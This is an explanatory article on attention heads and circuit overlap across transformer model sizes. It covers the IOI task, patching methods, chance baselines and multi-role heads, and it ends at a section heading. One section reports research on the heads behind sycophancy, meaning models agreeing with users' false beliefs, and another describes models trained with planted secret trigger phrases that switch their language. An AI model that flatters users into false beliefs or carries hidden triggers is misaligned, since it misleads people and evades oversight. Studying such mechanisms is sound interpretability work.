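# Circuit roles and attention heads in larger transformers: more heads or cleaner specialisation?

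## Attention heads, circuits and two kinds of overlap

An attention head is one of the parallel units in each layer of a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models. It moves information from earlier positions in a text to later ones. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which explains a model's behaviour through its internal parts, have traced particular abilities to small groups of heads, and some heads serve more than one ability. The amount of sharing can change with model size. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) found that two tasks shared most of their important heads in a medium-sized version of OpenAI's language model GPT-2, but that their top ten heads did not overlap in the largest version.

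A larger model might separate the tasks because it has more heads to spread them over, or because training gave each head a narrower job. Most published measurements fit both explanations because of what a head does and how researchers decide which heads a task uses.

### What a head computes

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the token that comes next. For every token position it keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, that starts as an encoding of the token and its place in the text. Each layer reads this vector and adds its output to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into logits, one raw score for each possible next token.

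Two kinds of component add to the residual stream: multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) and attention heads. MLPs transform the vector at one position at a time, and only attention heads carry information between positions. A head first multiplies the residual-stream vector $x_j$ at each position by a matrix $W_V$ to get a value vector $v_j$. To write to position $i$, it takes a weighted average of the value vectors at that position and earlier ones, $r_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$, where the attention weights $A_{ij}$ sum to one. It then multiplies $r_i$ by a matrix $W_O$ and adds the product to the residual stream at position $i$. To set the weights, the head uses two other matrices to compute a query vector for position $i$ and a key vector for each position $j$, and a closer match between query and key gives a larger weight. These two matrices therefore determine where the head attends, while $W_V$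 and $W_O$ determine what it copies from there.

Researchers treat heads as units because their outputs are added together. A layer with $H$ heads changes the residual stream from $x$ to $x + h_1(x) + \dots + h_H(x)$. Heads in the same layer do not depend on each other's outputs, so an experimenter can delete or replace one term and rerun the rest of the model. Each head also has its own matrices and works in a small space, often of 64 or 128 dimensions, within a residual stream of hundreds or thousands.

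A head may still do more than one thing. In one-layer models, Elhage and colleagues often found several phrase patterns in a single head, which has side effects. For example, a head that makes both "keep in mind" and "keep at bay" more likely must also make "keep in bay" and "keep at mind" more likely.

### The indirect object identification task

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked out how GPT-2 small, the smallest model of its family, completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right next token is "Mary", the indirect object, and the plausible wrong one is "John", the subject. They called the task indirect object identification (IOI) and measured success by the logit difference, the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, and their explanation uses 26 of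 them.

The circuit starts at the second "John", where duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and write its position into the residual stream, which marks the name as a repeat. Induction heads produce the same signal in a different way. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines an induction head by its behaviour on repeated random text: when a token A recurs, the head attends to the token B that followed A last time and raises the probability of B. It can find B because a previous-token head in an earlier layer has copied information about A to B's position. In the IOI sentence, the induction heads attend from the second "John" to the "and" after the first one, and later heads use their output to locate the first "John".

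The remaining steps happen at the last token, "to". Inhibition heads attend to the second "John", read the repeat signal there and write a signal that changes the mover heads' queries. Mover heads attend to names and copy whatever they attend to. With both occurrences of "John" inhibited, they attend mostly to "Mary" (0.59 on average) and raise its logit. Wang and colleagues tested the copying separately by passing name tokens through the mover heads' copying matrices. For each of the three mover heads, the input name was among the five highest logits more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

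Most of these roles are shared by several heads. GPT-2 small has four inhibition heads, for instance. Wang and colleagues disabled all three mover heads at once, and the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads compensated. They named the eight strongest of those other heads "backup mover heads". Two further heads, the negative mover heads, lower the logit of the name they attend to.

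A head's role depends partly on how the analyst defines it. The induction heads predict the next token on repeated random text but supply a position in the IOI sentence, which could count as one role or two.

IOI is still a standard test case. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) includes it in a benchmark for circuit-finding methods, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) returns to GPT-2 small to study the IOI prompts the model fails on.

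### How researchers find a circuit

A circuit is the subset of a model's components, with the connections between them, that accounts for its behaviour on one task. The simplest way to look for one is ablation, which means removing a component's contribution and seeing what the model loses. Wang and colleagues got noisy results when they set a head's output to zero, perhaps because later components rely on its usual output. They instead replaced the output with its average over sentences that had the same grammar but three unrelated names, which removed the information about which name was repeated and kept the rest.

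Ablation shows that a head matters but not which later components it acts through. Path patching tests one connection at a time. In Merullo and colleagues' version, the experimenter runs the model on the example sentence and on a twin in which Mary gives the drink, which changes the right answer to "John", and stores the activations from both runs. In a third run, on the twin, the experimenter inserts one sender head's output from the original sentence, holds the other attention heads at their stored values and lets only a chosen receiver recompute. In a fourth run, the experimenter uses the recomputed receiver and measures how much the logits change. Wang and colleagues used this method to work backwards from the logits. They found that mover heads acted directly on the logits and inhibition heads acted on the mover heads' queries, with duplicate-token and induction heads one step further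 back.

Patching needs fresh runs for every connection, which becomes slow in large models. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, estimate all the effects together from two forward passes and one backward pass. A connection's attribution score is the change in its activation between the two prompts, multiplied by the gradient of the performance measure with respect to that activation:

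$$(e_{\text{corrupted}} - e_{\text{clean}})^{\top} \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial e_{\text{clean}}}$$

This linear approximation can be poor. On a small model that completes Python documentation, Syed and colleagues found that the scores explained only about a quarter of the variation in the true patching effects ($R^2 = 0.27$). But on average across three tasks, the method recovered known circuits better than ACDC, a slower automated search that tests connections one by one with true patching.

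All these techniques end in a ranking, and somebody has to draw a line through it. Merullo and colleagues kept the top 2% of heads at each stage of path patching. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, instead searched for the smallest set of high-scoring connections that preserves at least 80% of the model's performance. Mueller and colleagues define this preserved share, the circuit's faithfulness, as

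$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is the logit difference for the circuit alone ($C$), for the full model ($N$) and for a model with every component ablated ($\varnothing$). The choice of line feeds straight into any count of shared heads. A flat 2% rule keeps about three heads in GPT-2 small and 24 in the largest GPT-2, whereas a top-ten rule keeps ten in each. The way of picking connections matters too: Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, obtained more faithful circuits partly by replacing the usual greedy choice with an optimisation over the whole set.

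A list of heads is also weaker evidence than it looks, because two circuits can have nearly the same components and perform very differently. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) describes an automatically found IOI circuit that contains at least 90% of the components Wang and colleagues identified by hand but has a faithfulness of 0%. Faithfulness scores can be misleading too. In experiments with known reference mechanisms, *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) found cases in which the score ranked another circuit of the same size above the reference, even though that circuit reproduced substantially less of the model's behaviour.

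### Task overlap, role overlap and a model with eight heads

Task overlap is the number of heads that the circuits of two tasks have in common. Role overlap is the number of heads that score high on two functions, whatever task the model is doing. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, measured role overlap. To score heads for induction, they fed each model a random 50-token sequence followed by a copy of itself, and added up the attention that each repeated token gave to the token after its first occurrence. They also scored the heads for a second function, which is to carry a compact representation of the task that a prompt's examples demonstrate. They then counted the heads in the top 2% on both scores.

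Either kind of overlap can be expressed as a count, as a share of one list, or as a Jaccard index, which is the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one. If two lists of ten heads share five, the overlap is 50% of each list and the Jaccard index is one third.

Two other quantities are easy to confuse with overlap. Heads per role is the number of heads that share one role, and roles per head is the number of roles one head performs. For example, a model might have eight heads and two roles, copying a name and detecting a repeat.

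| Arrangement | Heads that copy | Heads that detect repeats | Heads per role | Roles per working head | Role overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1–4 | 3–6 | 4 | 1.33 | 2 |
| Detection moves to heads 5–8 | 1–4 | 5–8 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Heads 3 and 4 each drop a role | 1–3 | 4–6 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| One head for each role | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

At the start, heads 3 and 4 do both jobs, and heads 7 and 8 do nothing. Moving their detection work to heads 7 and 8 removes the overlap and leaves four heads on each role. If head 3 instead stops detecting and head 4 stops copying, the same six heads do the work, but each role loses one. The overlap falls from two to zero in both cases, so it can't distinguish them on its own. In the last row, heads per role drops to one, while overlap and roles per head stay the same as in the row above.

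The number of roles times the average number of heads per role equals the number of working heads times the average number of roles per head, since both products count the same head–role pairs. At the starting point, 2 roles with an average of 4 heads each give eight pairs, as do 6 working heads with an average of about 1.33 roles each. The average number of roles per head can therefore fall because more heads are working or because there are fewer pairs.

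Task overlap can change even if nothing in the table does. Suppose heads 1 to 4 all copy, and two tasks both need copying. The tasks share two heads if both rely on heads 1 and 2, but none if one relies on heads 1 and 2 and the other on heads 3 and 4. Each head has the same role in both cases. Real heads are harder to classify because their role scores are graded, so a head with "one role" is a head with only one score above some threshold.

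### The two explanations and what "larger" means

According to the capacity explanation, overlap falls because a larger model has more heads to spread roles across. A smaller model with the same tendency to keep roles apart would still have to give some heads more than one role, because it has too few heads.

According to the specialisation explanation, overlap falls because training narrows each head's role more in larger models. If so, overlap could differ even between two models with the same number of heads.

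Small and large models rarely differ only in their number of heads. Model size usually means the number of parameters, the values learned in training, and a model can gain parameters through more layers, more heads per layer, a larger dimension per head or a wider residual stream. In the GPT-2 family, most of these increase together.

| Model | Layers | Heads per layer | Total heads | Head dimension | Width of residual stream | Parameters |
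|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 12 | 12 | 144 | 64 | 768 | 117 million |
| GPT-2 medium | 24 | 16 | 384 | 64 | 1,024 | 345 million |
| GPT-2 large | 36 | 20 | 720 | 64 | 1,280 | 774 million |
| GPT-2 XL | 48 | 25 | 1,200 | 64 | 1,600 | 1.6 billion |

From GPT-2 small to GPT-2 XL, only the head dimension stays fixed. XL has about eight times as many heads, four times as many layers and a residual stream twice as wide. The extra layers give later heads more earlier results to build on, and the wider stream leaves more room to keep signals apart. Any of these differences could affect how roles are distributed among heads. The head dimension also varies across the Pythia models, an open family from the research group EleutherAI, and in a few cases a model with more parameters has no more heads than a smaller one.

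## Heads shared between tasks in small and large models

The first evidence that larger models separate tasks came from an appendix to a paper about circuit reuse. Merullo and colleagues wanted to answer a common criticism of circuit analysis, that explaining one task reveals little about the next if a model uses a different circuit for each. They compared IOI with Colored Objects, a task that is worded very differently but might need the same steps. They adapted it from BIG-Bench, a large collection of test tasks for language models.

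A Colored Objects prompt gives a solved example, then describes three other objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one of them. GPT-2 small does badly on this task, so Merullo and colleagues moved to GPT-2 medium and first confirmed that the IOI circuit exists there too.

### Two copying tasks in three sizes of GPT-2

On Colored Objects, duplicate-token and induction heads link the object named in the question to its earlier mention. Content gatherer heads then carry information about that object to the last position, and mover heads attend to the three colours and copy one. When Merullo and colleagues stopped the content gatherers from attending to the question, accuracy fell from 49.6% to 35%, about the same as choosing randomly among the three colours. The same intervention on random heads from those layers had no effect.

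The two circuits differ mainly in the middle step, where Colored Objects uses content gatherers to steer the mover heads towards the right colour, while IOI uses inhibition heads. At a 2% cut-off, Merullo and colleagues found that of the 32 heads that appear in at least one circuit, 25 appear in both, a Jaccard index of 78%. Of the other seven, three inhibition heads and one negative mover head belong only to IOI, and three content gatherers belong only to Colored Objects. The shared heads make up a larger part of each circuit taken alone, at 25 of 29 heads for IOI and 25 of 28 for Colored Objects.

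The four heads counted as IOI-only, three inhibition heads and the negative mover, are also active on Colored Objects. The inhibition heads spread their attention over all the colours, so they send the movers no useful signal. When Merullo and colleagues forced all four heads to attend to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose from 49.6% to 93.7%. The movers also attended less to the wrong colours, as expected from the IOI circuit. These heads can evidently do the same job on both tasks, although the overlap count excludes them.

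Merullo and colleagues ran only a preliminary analysis of GPT-2 large and GPT-2 XL. They patched each head's direct path to the logits and listed the ten strongest heads for each task. Five heads, all of them movers, appeared on both lists in GPT-2 large, but no heads did in GPT-2 XL.

They suggested that a larger model has more "paths" through the network, so two tasks are less likely to use exactly the same heads. This is an early form of the capacity explanation. They also checked what XL's ten IOI heads do on Colored Objects. Four act as movers on both tasks, and a fifth acts as a negative mover on both. These five heads keep their roles but aren't in the Colored Objects top ten, so the drop to zero in task overlap is not evidence that they have narrower roles than the movers in smaller models.

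### Chance overlap

Two lists of heads can share a few members by accident, so an overlap needs a baseline. Suppose a model has $N$ heads and each list contains $K$ of them, drawn at random. Any head on the second list has a probability of $K/N$ of being on the first. The second list has $K$ heads, so the expected number of shared heads is

$$K \times \frac{K}{N} = \frac{K^2}{N}$$

For two top-ten lists, that is 100/720 = 0.14 heads in GPT-2 large and 100/1,200 = 0.08 in GPT-2 XL.

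The hypergeometric distribution gives the probability of each possible count. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, use it for top-ten lists of this kind. With the first list fixed, a second list that shares exactly $x$ heads with it must take $x$ of those $K$ heads and $K - x$ of the other $N - K$:

$$P(X = x) = \frac{\binom{K}{x}\binom{N-K}{K-x}}{\binom{N}{K}}$$

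In GPT-2 large, two random lists of heads would share five or more heads only about 4 times in 100 million, so the observed overlap is far above chance. In GPT-2 XL, two random lists would share no heads 92% of the time, so the observed lack of overlap can't be distinguished from chance.

The test for XL can only detect sharing. Even two heads shared between the tasks' top-ten lists would stand out, because random lists share two or more only about 0.3% of the time. But no result could show that training had actively kept the tasks apart, because the lowest possible count, zero, is also what chance predicts.

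The difference between the two models is harder to attribute to chance. If each of GPT-2 XL's ten IOI heads had an even chance of being on the other task's list, as in GPT-2 large, there would be only about a one in a thousand chance that none of them were on it. This calculation assumes that the heads are independent, which they are not, and the comparison covers only one pair of tasks in one model of each size.

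### Why 78%, five and zero are not one series

The three GPT-2 results (78%, 50% and no overlap) don't establish a steady decline, because they don't all cover the same heads. The figure for GPT-2 medium covers the whole circuit, including the duplicate-token and induction heads at the start, while the other two cover only the heads that act directly on the output. Merullo and colleagues don't give a top-ten overlap for GPT-2 medium, but the five Colored Objects movers they name there are all IOI movers as well, which suggests that overlap at the last step was high in that model too.

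The length of the lists also matters. Ten heads make up 1.4% of GPT-2 large but only 0.8% of GPT-2 XL, so a top-ten rule takes a thinner slice of the larger model. Other rules change the number of heads and the chance baseline:

| Rule | GPT-2 large: heads kept | Expected by chance | GPT-2 XL: heads kept | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten | 10 | 0.14 | 10 | 0.08 |
| Top 2% | 14 | 0.27 | 24 | 0.48 |
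| Square root of $N$, rounded up | 27 | 1.01 | 35 | 1.02 |

Comparing a smaller fraction of the heads that two tasks use can lower the measured overlap, even if both tasks use exactly the same heads. Suppose two tasks rely on the same 20 mover heads, but the heads' importance rankings are unrelated across the tasks. The two top-ten lists will share five heads on average. With 40 shared mover heads, the lists will share only 2.5 on average.

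The strongest heads for a task may also be the least shared with other tasks. *K-MSHC* (2025) reports that in a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters, the circuits for grammar and arithmetic overlapped by about 20% under a loose cutoff, but the strongest heads for different tasks hardly overlapped. A list longer than the top ten might therefore have included shared heads in GPT-2 XL.

### A layer-matched baseline

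The formula $K^2/N$ assumes that every head in the model is equally likely to make a list. Heads that act directly on the output tend to sit in later layers, so two lists of such heads will coincide more often than the formula predicts, whatever the tasks are. A layer-matched baseline corrects for this. It keeps the number of heads that each list has in each layer and shuffles only which heads they are. If the lists have $a_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ heads in layer $\ell$, and each layer has $H$ heads, the expected overlap is

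$$\sum_\ell \frac{a_\ell \, b_\ell}{H}$$

Merullo and colleagues give the layer of every head on their lists, so the baseline is easy to calculate. In GPT-2 large, both lists have heads in layers 21, 22, 23, 26 and 27. IOI has one head in each of these layers, while Colored Objects has two in layers 21 and 23 and one in each of the others. Multiplying the two counts for each layer and adding the results gives 7. With 20 heads per layer, the expected overlap is 7/20 = 0.35, two and a half times the simple estimate.

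Five shared heads is still far more than that. IOI has only one head in each of the five layers that both tasks use, so five is also the most these layers allow. Shuffling heads within layers would produce this much overlap about once in 800,000 times.

In GPT-2 XL, the lists have only layers 28, 40 and 42 in common, and each list has one head in each of those layers. If heads were picked at random within each layer, the expected overlap would be 3/25 = 0.12 heads, and there would be no overlap 88% of the time. Matching by layer therefore doesn't change the conclusion for either model.

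Much of the separation between the IOI and Colored Objects heads in GPT-2 XL is between layers. Nine of the ten IOI heads lie in layers 35 to 42, while eight of the ten Colored Objects heads lie in layers 21 to 33. The average layer is 37.5 for IOI and 30.4 for Colored Objects, a gap of about seven layers, compared with less than two in GPT-2 large. A deeper model could therefore have room for this separation even with no more heads in each layer.

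### Sycophancy and lying in models up to 72 billion parameters

Many later models have several times as many heads as GPT-2 XL. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) compares the heads behind two behaviours in twelve open models from five companies, plus a retrained version of one of them. The thirteen checkpoints have between 208 and 5,120 heads each. One behaviour is sycophancy, meaning agreeing with a user's false belief. Its prompts state an answer to a trivia question and ask "Am I correct?" The other is what Pandey calls factual lying, although its prompts only ask whether a statement is true or false.

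For each task, Pandey compared prompts that contain a wrong answer with prompts that contain a correct one. A head's score is the size of the change in what it writes to the residual stream at the last token:

$$w = \lVert W_O(\bar{v}^{+} - \bar{v}^{-}) \rVert$$

Here $\bar{v}^{+}$ and $\bar{v}^{-}$ are the head's average outputs under the two conditions, before multiplication by $W_O$. The two tasks used different trivia questions, so a head could not score high on both just by responding to the same names.

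Pandey kept the top $K = \sqrt{N}$ heads for each task, rounded up, which holds the expected chance overlap at about one head in every model. The number of shared heads divided by $K$ gives the shared fraction. Dividing the shared heads by chance overlap instead would be misleading here, because even a constant shared fraction would produce a ratio that grows with $\sqrt{N}$. Three of the families include more than one size:

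| Model | Heads | $K$ | Shared heads | Shared fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2B | 208 | 15 | 13 | 0.87 |
| Gemma 2, 9B | 672 | 26 | 16 | 0.62 |
| Gemma 2, 27B | 1,472 | 39 | 26 | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 336 | 19 | 11 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5, 32B | 2,560 | 51 | 30 | 0.59 |
| Qwen2.5, 72B | 5,120 | 72 | 48 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 1,024 | 32 | 21 | 0.66 |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | 5,120 | 72 | 57 | 0.79 |

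The shared fraction does not fall with model size, even though the slice again shrinks from 7% of the heads in the smallest model to 1.4% in the largest. In the Gemma family, the shared fraction drops between the two smaller models and then rises slightly, while in the other two families the largest model has the highest value. Across all thirteen checkpoints, the average is 0.69 for models with fewer than 1,000 heads, 0.65 for those with 1,000 to 2,000 and 0.69 for those with more. The lowest value is 0.40, for Phi-4, a mid-sized model with 1,600 heads.

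To control for how heads are distributed across layers, Pandey shuffled the head labels within each layer 10,000 times and recounted the overlap each time. The real overlap exceeded the shuffled overlap on all eight checkpoints tested, with $p < 10^{-4}$, the lowest threshold that 10,000 shuffles can test.

These results rule out the simplest version of the capacity explanation, in which having more heads is enough for a model to separate any two tasks. Gemma 2 27B has more heads than GPT-2 XL, yet its two tasks still share two thirds of their top heads. Extra heads may still give a model room to separate tasks, but it may gain little from separating two tasks that both depend on recognising a wrong answer.

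Pandey's comparison also uses a different method from the GPT-2 one. It scores each head by how much the head's output changes between true and false claims. Both tasks contrast true with false claims, so the method will produce some overlap by design. A head with large output weights will also tend to score high on any contrast, and shuffling within layers doesn't correct for that.

A high score doesn't show that a task needs the head, either. When Pandey silenced the 13 shared heads in Gemma 2 2B, sycophancy rose from 28% to 81%, but accuracy on the true-or-false questions only went from 69% to 70%. By that test, only the sycophancy task depends on the shared heads.

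Pandey repeated the ranking in three smaller models with activation patching, which is closer to the method Merullo and colleagues used. Activation patching inserts a head's output from a prompt with the correct answer into a run with the wrong one and measures the change in the logits. Among the top 15 heads, the tasks shared 10 in Gemma 2 2B and 11 in Qwen2.5 1.5B, but only 3 in Llama 3.1 8B. Three is well above the 0.22 expected by chance, but much lower than the 21 of 32 that the first score gave for the same model.

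So a causal ranking with a fixed list length shows less overlap in the largest of these models, as it did in GPT-2. Size may not be the cause, because the three models come from different families and 15 heads make up 7% of the heads in the smallest but 1.5% in the largest. However, Pandey's path patching suggests real sharing in a larger model. In both Gemma 2 2B and the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4, the causal effects of individual connections were almost perfectly correlated between tasks ($r > 0.97$).

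Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B have the same number of heads and the same base weights, but Llama 3.3 received different training afterwards, which cut sycophancy from 39% to 3.5%. The tasks shared 57 of 72 heads in Llama 3.1 and 51 in Llama 3.3. Later training can therefore change the overlap slightly without any change in capacity, though this evidence comes from a single pair of models.

### Closely and loosely related tasks

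Merullo and colleagues traced two more tasks in GPT-2 medium that they expected to work differently. In Greater Than, the model completes a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. In World Capitals, it names a country's capital. They report that IOI shares 17% of the Greater Than circuit and 25% of the World Capitals circuit. These figures are not directly comparable with the 78% for IOI and Colored Objects, which counts only heads, because at least half of the components in both new circuits are MLPs. Counting only heads, IOI shares 3 of 9 with Greater Than and 4 of 7 with World Capitals, compared with 25 of 28 with Colored Objects. Chance would give less than one shared head with either Greater Than or World Capitals.

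Related tasks therefore share more heads, but unrelated tasks still share far more than random lists would. Most of the shared heads have roles that many tasks could use. IOI and Greater Than have three induction heads in common, and the four heads shared with World Capitals are movers. Chance overlap is the right baseline for testing whether two lists are connected at all, but the overlap between unrelated tasks in the same model is a better baseline for testing whether two tasks share a particular method.

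Other comparisons also show more overlap between related tasks. In *Circuit Compositions* (2024), the circuits for most pairs of string-editing operations had a Jaccard index of 0.20 to 0.30, but reversing, swapping and shifting reached 0.36 to 0.42. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* gives values of at least 0.6 for variants of the Greater Than task. It also reports that the circuit for naming a word's category works well on matching countries with capitals, but not vice versa. An overlap count can't show this asymmetry because it is the same in both directions.

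Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, argue that earlier work, including the 78% result, did not establish whether shared components reflect a shared method or are just needed for every task. They extracted circuits for six tasks, including IOI, arithmetic and school science questions, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. Removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit did. With a second attribution method, the difference was 5.4 points.

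Their objection applies mostly to MLPs. In Llama 3.2 3B, all six circuits shared 17 components, of which 14 were MLPs and only three were attention heads. One of those heads attends mostly to the start-of-text marker, which suggests that it does little specific to any task. Merullo and colleagues' 25 shared components are all attention heads, and 25 of 28 is a much larger overlap than IOI has with Greater Than or World Capitals.

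Pandey tested the effect of task relatedness in Gemma 2 2B by changing one of the tasks. The overlap stayed at 13 of 15 heads with a different question-answering task that still required judging correctness, but fell to 5 when the new task did not require it. Overlap was 4 to 7 times chance for sentiment and topic tasks and 12 to 25 times chance for tasks about correctness. Part of this gap is arithmetic, because the second range includes larger models, in which the same shared fraction gives a higher ratio to chance.

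Larger models do not consistently separate closely related tasks. Lasnier and colleagues studied Gaperon, a model family whose developers had planted secret phrases in the training data that make the models switch from English to French or German. They used activation patching to find the ten heads most responsible for each switch, a measurement similar to the one in GPT-2. The French and German lists shared three heads at 1 billion parameters, five at 8 billion and six at 24 billion (Jaccard indices of 0.18, 0.33 and 0.43). The same top-ten rule gave no overlap in GPT-2 XL. The rise with size may be partly an artefact, since the French results in the smallest model were very noisy and noise makes a ranking less reliable.

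*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compares tasks in which a model rates text. In a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, any two of these tasks shared about half or more of their components. In the 27-billion-parameter version, the tasks overlapped less in their specific connections but still used largely the same components. Two tasks can therefore share many components but connect them differently.

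There is much less evidence across model sizes for loosely related tasks. Pandey added a third task, agreeing with a user on matters of opinion such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, and counted the heads in the top $K$ for all three tasks. The counts were 4 of 15 in Gemma 2 2B, 23 of 34 in Qwen3 8B and 24 of 72 in Llama 3.1 70B, so the shared fraction doesn't fall steadily with model size. But these heads write in nearly perpendicular directions for opinions and factual errors (cosine below 0.14), so they carry different content for the two tasks. A count of shared heads doesn't show whether that is one role with different inputs or two roles in one head.

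## The capacity explanation: more heads leave room for separate roles

The capacity explanation begins with a counting argument. Suppose a model needs $R$ roles and each role needs $k$ heads, so giving every role its own heads takes $Rk$ heads. If the model has only $N < Rk$ heads, some heads must perform more than one role, regardless of training. The average number of roles per head is then at least $Rk/N$.

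Suppose a model has 30 roles and each role uses 8 heads, which makes 240 head–role pairs. A model with 144 heads, like GPT-2 small, is 96 heads short, so each head must fill 1.67 roles on average. A model with 384 heads, like GPT-2 medium, has enough for each role to have its own 8, with 144 left over. The same roles could overlap in the smaller model and separate completely in the larger one, even if training works the same way in both.

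The shortage makes some overlap unavoidable, but it doesn't determine which roles share heads or how many heads any two roles share. The 144-head model could give 96 heads two roles each and the other 48 heads one role each. Those 96 shared heads would be divided among 435 pairs of roles, so two roles would share only 0.22 heads on average, half of what random assignment would produce. Alternatively, four heads could take part in all 30 roles, with four more heads reserved for each role. Every pair of roles would then share half of its heads.

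A weaker form of the explanation doesn't need a shortage. If each role took its 8 heads at random, the probability that a given one of those heads had no other role would be

$$\left(1 - \frac{8}{N}\right)^{29}$$

This is 19% with 144 heads, 54% with 384 and 82% with 1,200, the number in GPT-2 XL. Sharing becomes less likely as $N$ grows, even though nothing forces the circuits onto separate heads. Merullo and colleagues make this kind of argument when they suggest that larger models have more "paths". In the strict form, overlap can disappear once $N$ reaches $Rk$, while in the weaker form it shrinks gradually and never reaches zero.

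Extra heads may give training more chances to learn a useful attention pattern, even though it doesn't pick heads at random. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026), small transformers with more heads reached a lower final loss on two synthetic tasks. The proposed reason is that heads learn attention patterns independently, so having more heads makes it more likely that one learns the right pattern. If that is correct, a larger model is also more likely to learn a new pattern in a head that has no other role. However, the experiment measured loss, not roles, and adding heads also added parameters.

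### How one head can hold two roles

A head uses the same matrices for every input, but its attention weights change with the input. The score that sets the weight from position $i$ to position $j$ is proportional to $x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K x_j$. Suppose $W_Q^\top W_K$ is a sum of two parts, $M_A + M_B$, where $M_A$ matches repeated names (role A) and $M_B$ matches line breaks (role B). On a sentence with a repeated name but no line break, only $M_A$ produces high scores, so the head performs role A. In the reverse case, it performs role B.

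The output can divide in the same way. If $W_O W_V = C_A + C_B$ and the two parts write in different directions, later components can distinguish which role the head has just performed. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with an MLP neuron, which writes along a single direction. Distinguishing a neuron's two meanings therefore takes other neurons, but a head's two roles may be distinguishable from its output alone.

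Roles that share a head can still interfere with each other. One reason is that the head's attention weights must sum to one. Suppose each role alone would put 0.9 of the head's attention on its target. If both targets appear in the same text with equally high scores, each gets only 0.47. The roles can also interfere in the head's output. When role A attends to position $j$, the head writes $C_A x_j + C_B x_j$, and the second term is noise unless $x_j$ contains nothing that $C_B$ reads. Elhage and colleagues' "keep in bay" example shows the same kind of side effect.

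Sharing a head is therefore hardest for roles that must work on the same input. Hsu and Xu (2026), in *Attention-based representations for multi-task computation*, study an extreme case in which a head reads a list of whole numbers and linear classifiers must recover both the smallest and the largest from its output. One small head can do either job. To do both, it needs a dimension or numerical precision that grows at least in proportion to the square root of the list's length, provided the range of possible numbers is large enough. Two small heads can do both jobs without this growth.

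The difficulty is that each number has a fixed attention weight. If larger numbers get more weight, the smallest number in a list barely affects the output, and if smaller numbers get more weight, the largest barely affects it. In the theorem, the head's query never changes, but a real head's query depends on the text, so the head can hold two roles more easily if they come up in different places in the text.

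### Heads with several roles

*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) cites a clear example from a four-layer transformer with no MLPs. One head in that model acts as an induction head in some places, while in others it attends to the previous few tokens or to an earlier, similar indentation in code. Researchers tested each behaviour by making the head attend only to the start-of-text marker at the position where the behaviour mattered:

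| Behaviour | Correct top predictions, head intact | Correct top predictions, attention redirected |
|---|---|---|
| Induction | 93% | 25% |
| Matching indentation | 100% | 4% |
| Attending to previous tokens | 100% | 80% |

The same redirection at other positions had little effect. So the head has at least two roles that the model depends on, and probably a third.

A survey of GPT-2 small suggests that such heads are the norm. It used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite a model's activations as a few active features from a large learned set. Researchers inspected the ten features that each of the 144 heads contributed to most, and estimated that at least 90% of the heads have several unrelated roles. They found that 9% plausibly had a single role and another 5% mostly had one.

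The 90% figure could be too high, because an analyst may see several roles where there is one broad role. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) describes the same survey as failed attempts to interpret more than 90% of the heads. *HeadVis* gives an example of the problem, a head in Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 3.5 that earlier work had identified as selecting answers to multiple-choice questions. Luger and colleagues found that it also responds to sentiment classification and to dialogue, with different features active each time. But the head's key matrix maps many of these features close together, so their best guess is that it has one general role, finding content that the model has marked as relevant. On the other hand, the survey could have missed roles, since it looked at only ten features per head.

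Role definitions can also inflate the number of roles a head appears to have. In *The heads hypothesis*, Pande, Budhraja and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, an earlier language model that also has 144 heads in its base version. They assigned a role to a head if it gave the tokens relevant to that role more than three times its average attention. One head had eight of the nine roles they tested. On average across four tasks, 71% of the heads that attended to grammatically related words also counted as local heads, which attend to nearby words. But grammatically related words are often next to each other, so a single attention pattern can satisfy both definitions, and these heads may be doing only one thing.

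Larger models also have heads with several roles. Luger and colleagues describe an early-layer head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that measures the width of a line of text by attending from one line break to the previous one. The same head also connects the two tokens of a year such as 1776 and the pieces of a long word such as "interpretability". These three behaviours form separate clusters in the head's queries, keys and outputs, which makes a single broad role unlikely. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) reports heads that each handle several relations between words in models with 1 to 9 billion parameters.

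### Attention head superposition

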